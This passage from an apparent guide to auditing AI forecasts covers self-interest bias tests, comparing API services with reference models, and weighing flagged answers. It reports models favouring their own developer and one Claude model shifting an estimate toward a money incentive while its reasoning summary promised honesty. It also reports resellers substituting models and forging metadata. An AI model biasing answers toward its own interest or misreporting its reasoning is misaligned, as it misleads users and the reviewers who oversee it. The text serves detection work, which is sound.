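If someone might profit from a gap, the tester can change only who would profit and see whether the answer changes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, varying which AI company the user mentioned possibly investing in. The event is the same in each version, so the forecast should be too. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

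The changed detail must not carry information about the right answer. In another test, coding agents graded texts that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Every agent gave higher marks to texts labelled with a more capable model's name. This bias may come from an expectation about quality rather than an interest in the outcome. Comparing the names of two rival developers' older models is more informative. Anthropic's agent favoured the name Claude Opus 3 over GPT-4o, while OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets.

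A taste that all models share can also look like self-interest. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data in which five models chose between product descriptions. They picked GPT-4's descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Anyone who watched only GPT-4 choose would have concluded that it preferred its own work. After allowing for the shared taste, the average preference for a model's own text was about two percentage points, small enough to be chance. (The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on that business.)

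The remedy is to ask models from both sides:

interest effect = (A's rating of A − A's rating of B) − (B's rating of A − B's rating of B)

If both sides rate A ten points higher, the effect is zero. Some preferences remain after this comparison. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that, when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers and other developers' models did so in 15%. Familiarity with Claude from training could still explain part of that difference.

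A cleaner test is to use a single model and change which side it is told it is on. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-4o was given either its true identity or a false one. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average preference for GPT over Gemini was 0.94 with the true identity and 0.002 with the false one. GPT and Gemini were the same in both conditions, so their quality can't explain the shift.

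Even a clean result shows only that the answer follows an interest, not that anyone ordered the bias. Betley and colleagues point out that when an answer doesn't change, the model may have no preference about which side wins.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Many people use AI models through companies that didn't build them and don't let customers see what is running. If a flagged answer came through such a service, the tester can ask a reference copy of the same model the same question, on their own computers or through the model's developer. If the copy also answers 40%, the service is probably not the cause. This check can't detect a slant that the developer trained into the model, because it would appear in both.

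For a more general test, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the service and the reference copy. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test statistic is

difference = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

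If pairs of answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and pairs from different sources match at 9, the difference between the sources is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and counts how often the difference is at least 6.

In simulations, the test detected compressed, watermarked and otherwise altered models with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the versions that Meta had published. Chance alone should have produced about 0.3 flags at their 1% threshold. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose services all passed.)

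A difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. The company may have stored the model's numbers less precisely to save money, or made a mistake in its settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that different software running the same model can produce false results, and that the test usually missed compression in smaller models.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the service's answer among answers from the reference copy. Over many prompts, an honest service's answers should land at every rank about equally often. This test detected complete replacement of a model more reliably than a test like Gao and colleagues'.

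Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for services that replace only some of the answers. They measure how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjust for shifts that affect the whole batch, and count the answers that remain more than three standard deviations out. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, they caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in 79 to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to every request.

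The reference answers must come from the same conditions as the answer under test. In Tian's *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), one Gemma model asked for a random digit answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one. Comparing the later answers with a reference from fresh conversations would make an honest service look fraudulent, so Tian's test sends the same conversation history to the reference copy.

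Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, checking eight models on each. Eleven of the 24 reseller-model combinations failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to special prompts. The team also measured error rates on services it had built.

| Test | Honest services | False-alarm rate |
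|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint test, run by Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3% |
| Gao and colleagues' test, run by Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 4.7% |
| Gao and colleagues' test in long conversations, reference from fresh ones | 9 models | 55–100% |
| Tian's test, reference with the same history | 2 models | 5.6% |
| Mei and colleagues' test | 26 | at most 6.9% |
| The same, calibrated without some legitimate settings | 26 | up to 26.9% |

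The 26.9% figure is for the service run by the model's own developer. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 combinations should have failed by chance, so most of the eleven failures probably reflect real differences. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude, however, that the operators meant to deceive.

### Reading the logs and messages

Records of what happened can settle questions that the answers alone can't. Server logs can reveal a fault, and a search history shows whether a forecaster read an article its peers missed. Instructions or messages can show intent and coordination, as the Barclays submitter's message did.

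A model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of its instructions. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The model started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning contained repeated promises of an honest estimate, so a reviewer who trusted it would have cleared the answer.

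Records can also be incomplete or false. Tian notes that a reseller can forge the technical data it returns with each answer, so a tester should get logs from someone other than the suspect where possible. An empty message log clears a member only if it covers every channel the member could have used.

### Putting the checks together

Suppose a flag comes from a rule with 14% precision, like the lenient rule at a base rate of 1%. The odds of manipulation are 14 to 86. The output then fails a further check that manipulated outputs fail 50% of the time and honest ones 5%, a ratio of ten:

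14/86 × 10 = 1.63

Odds of 1.63 to 1 mean a 62% probability that the output was manipulated. That justifies more investigation, but nearly four in ten such outputs would be honest. If the output had passed the check, the probability would have fallen only to about 8%, because half of manipulated outputs pass.

It is tempting to add another check with a ratio of ten and multiply again, which would give 94%. This is right only if the checks are independent among honest outputs and among manipulated ones. The general rule, for checks *A* and *B*, is

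odds after both = odds after the flag × P(*A* | *M*) / P(*A* | not *M*) × P(*B* | *M*, *A*) / P(*B* | not *M*, *A*)

The last fraction depends on how often outputs that have already failed *A* also fail *B*. Suppose the member differs from a reference copy of the same model and also does badly on recently resolved questions. An outdated news index would cause both failures without any manipulation. If 40% of the honest outputs that fail the comparison also fail on the resolved questions, the last fraction is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and the probability rises only from 62% to 67%.

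A flag and the result of a later check can have the same cause. The ratio of ten should therefore come from honest outputs that the outlier rule flagged, since these are more likely than other honest outputs to contain faults or outdated information. A second panel of models is an especially poor way to confirm a flag, because if both panels learned the same mistake, the second will repeat the first one's consensus and add almost no evidence.

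### What to do with the answer in the meantime

These checks can take days, and someone may need the panel's forecast today. Leaving out the flagged answer of 40% lowers the panel's mean from 14.6% to 11.4%, but its median only from 12% to 11.5%. A tester who uses the median can often postpone the decision about the flagged answer because keeping or dropping it changes the forecast so little.

The usual objection to excluding flagged answers is that it suppresses honest dissent. At 14% precision, the tester would discard about six honest answers for every manipulated one. A lone dissenter is sometimes the only member who is right, and members who expect to be excluded for disagreeing have a reason to copy the others. An attacker could even exploit the outlier rule by planting a false article where only the most thorough forecaster will find it, so that the rule removes that forecaster.

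The objection is much weaker once a check has found a specific defect, such as the wrong model or a search that returned last month's news. The tester then excludes the answer because of the defect, not because it was unusual, and can often fix the problem and ask again.

Giving the answer less weight is a compromise. If the probability of manipulation is 62%, the tester might count the answer as 0.38 of a vote, which gives a mean of 12.7%. The member keeps some influence whether it is honest or manipulative, and the weight depends on rough estimates of probability.

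Reporting the result both with and without the flagged answer is usually better, because it keeps the dissent visible and shows whether it matters. Suppose a client will act if the risk is above 13%. Both medians are below that, so the client can decide without waiting for the investigation. The means fall on either side of 13%, so a decision based on them would depend on one disputed answer.
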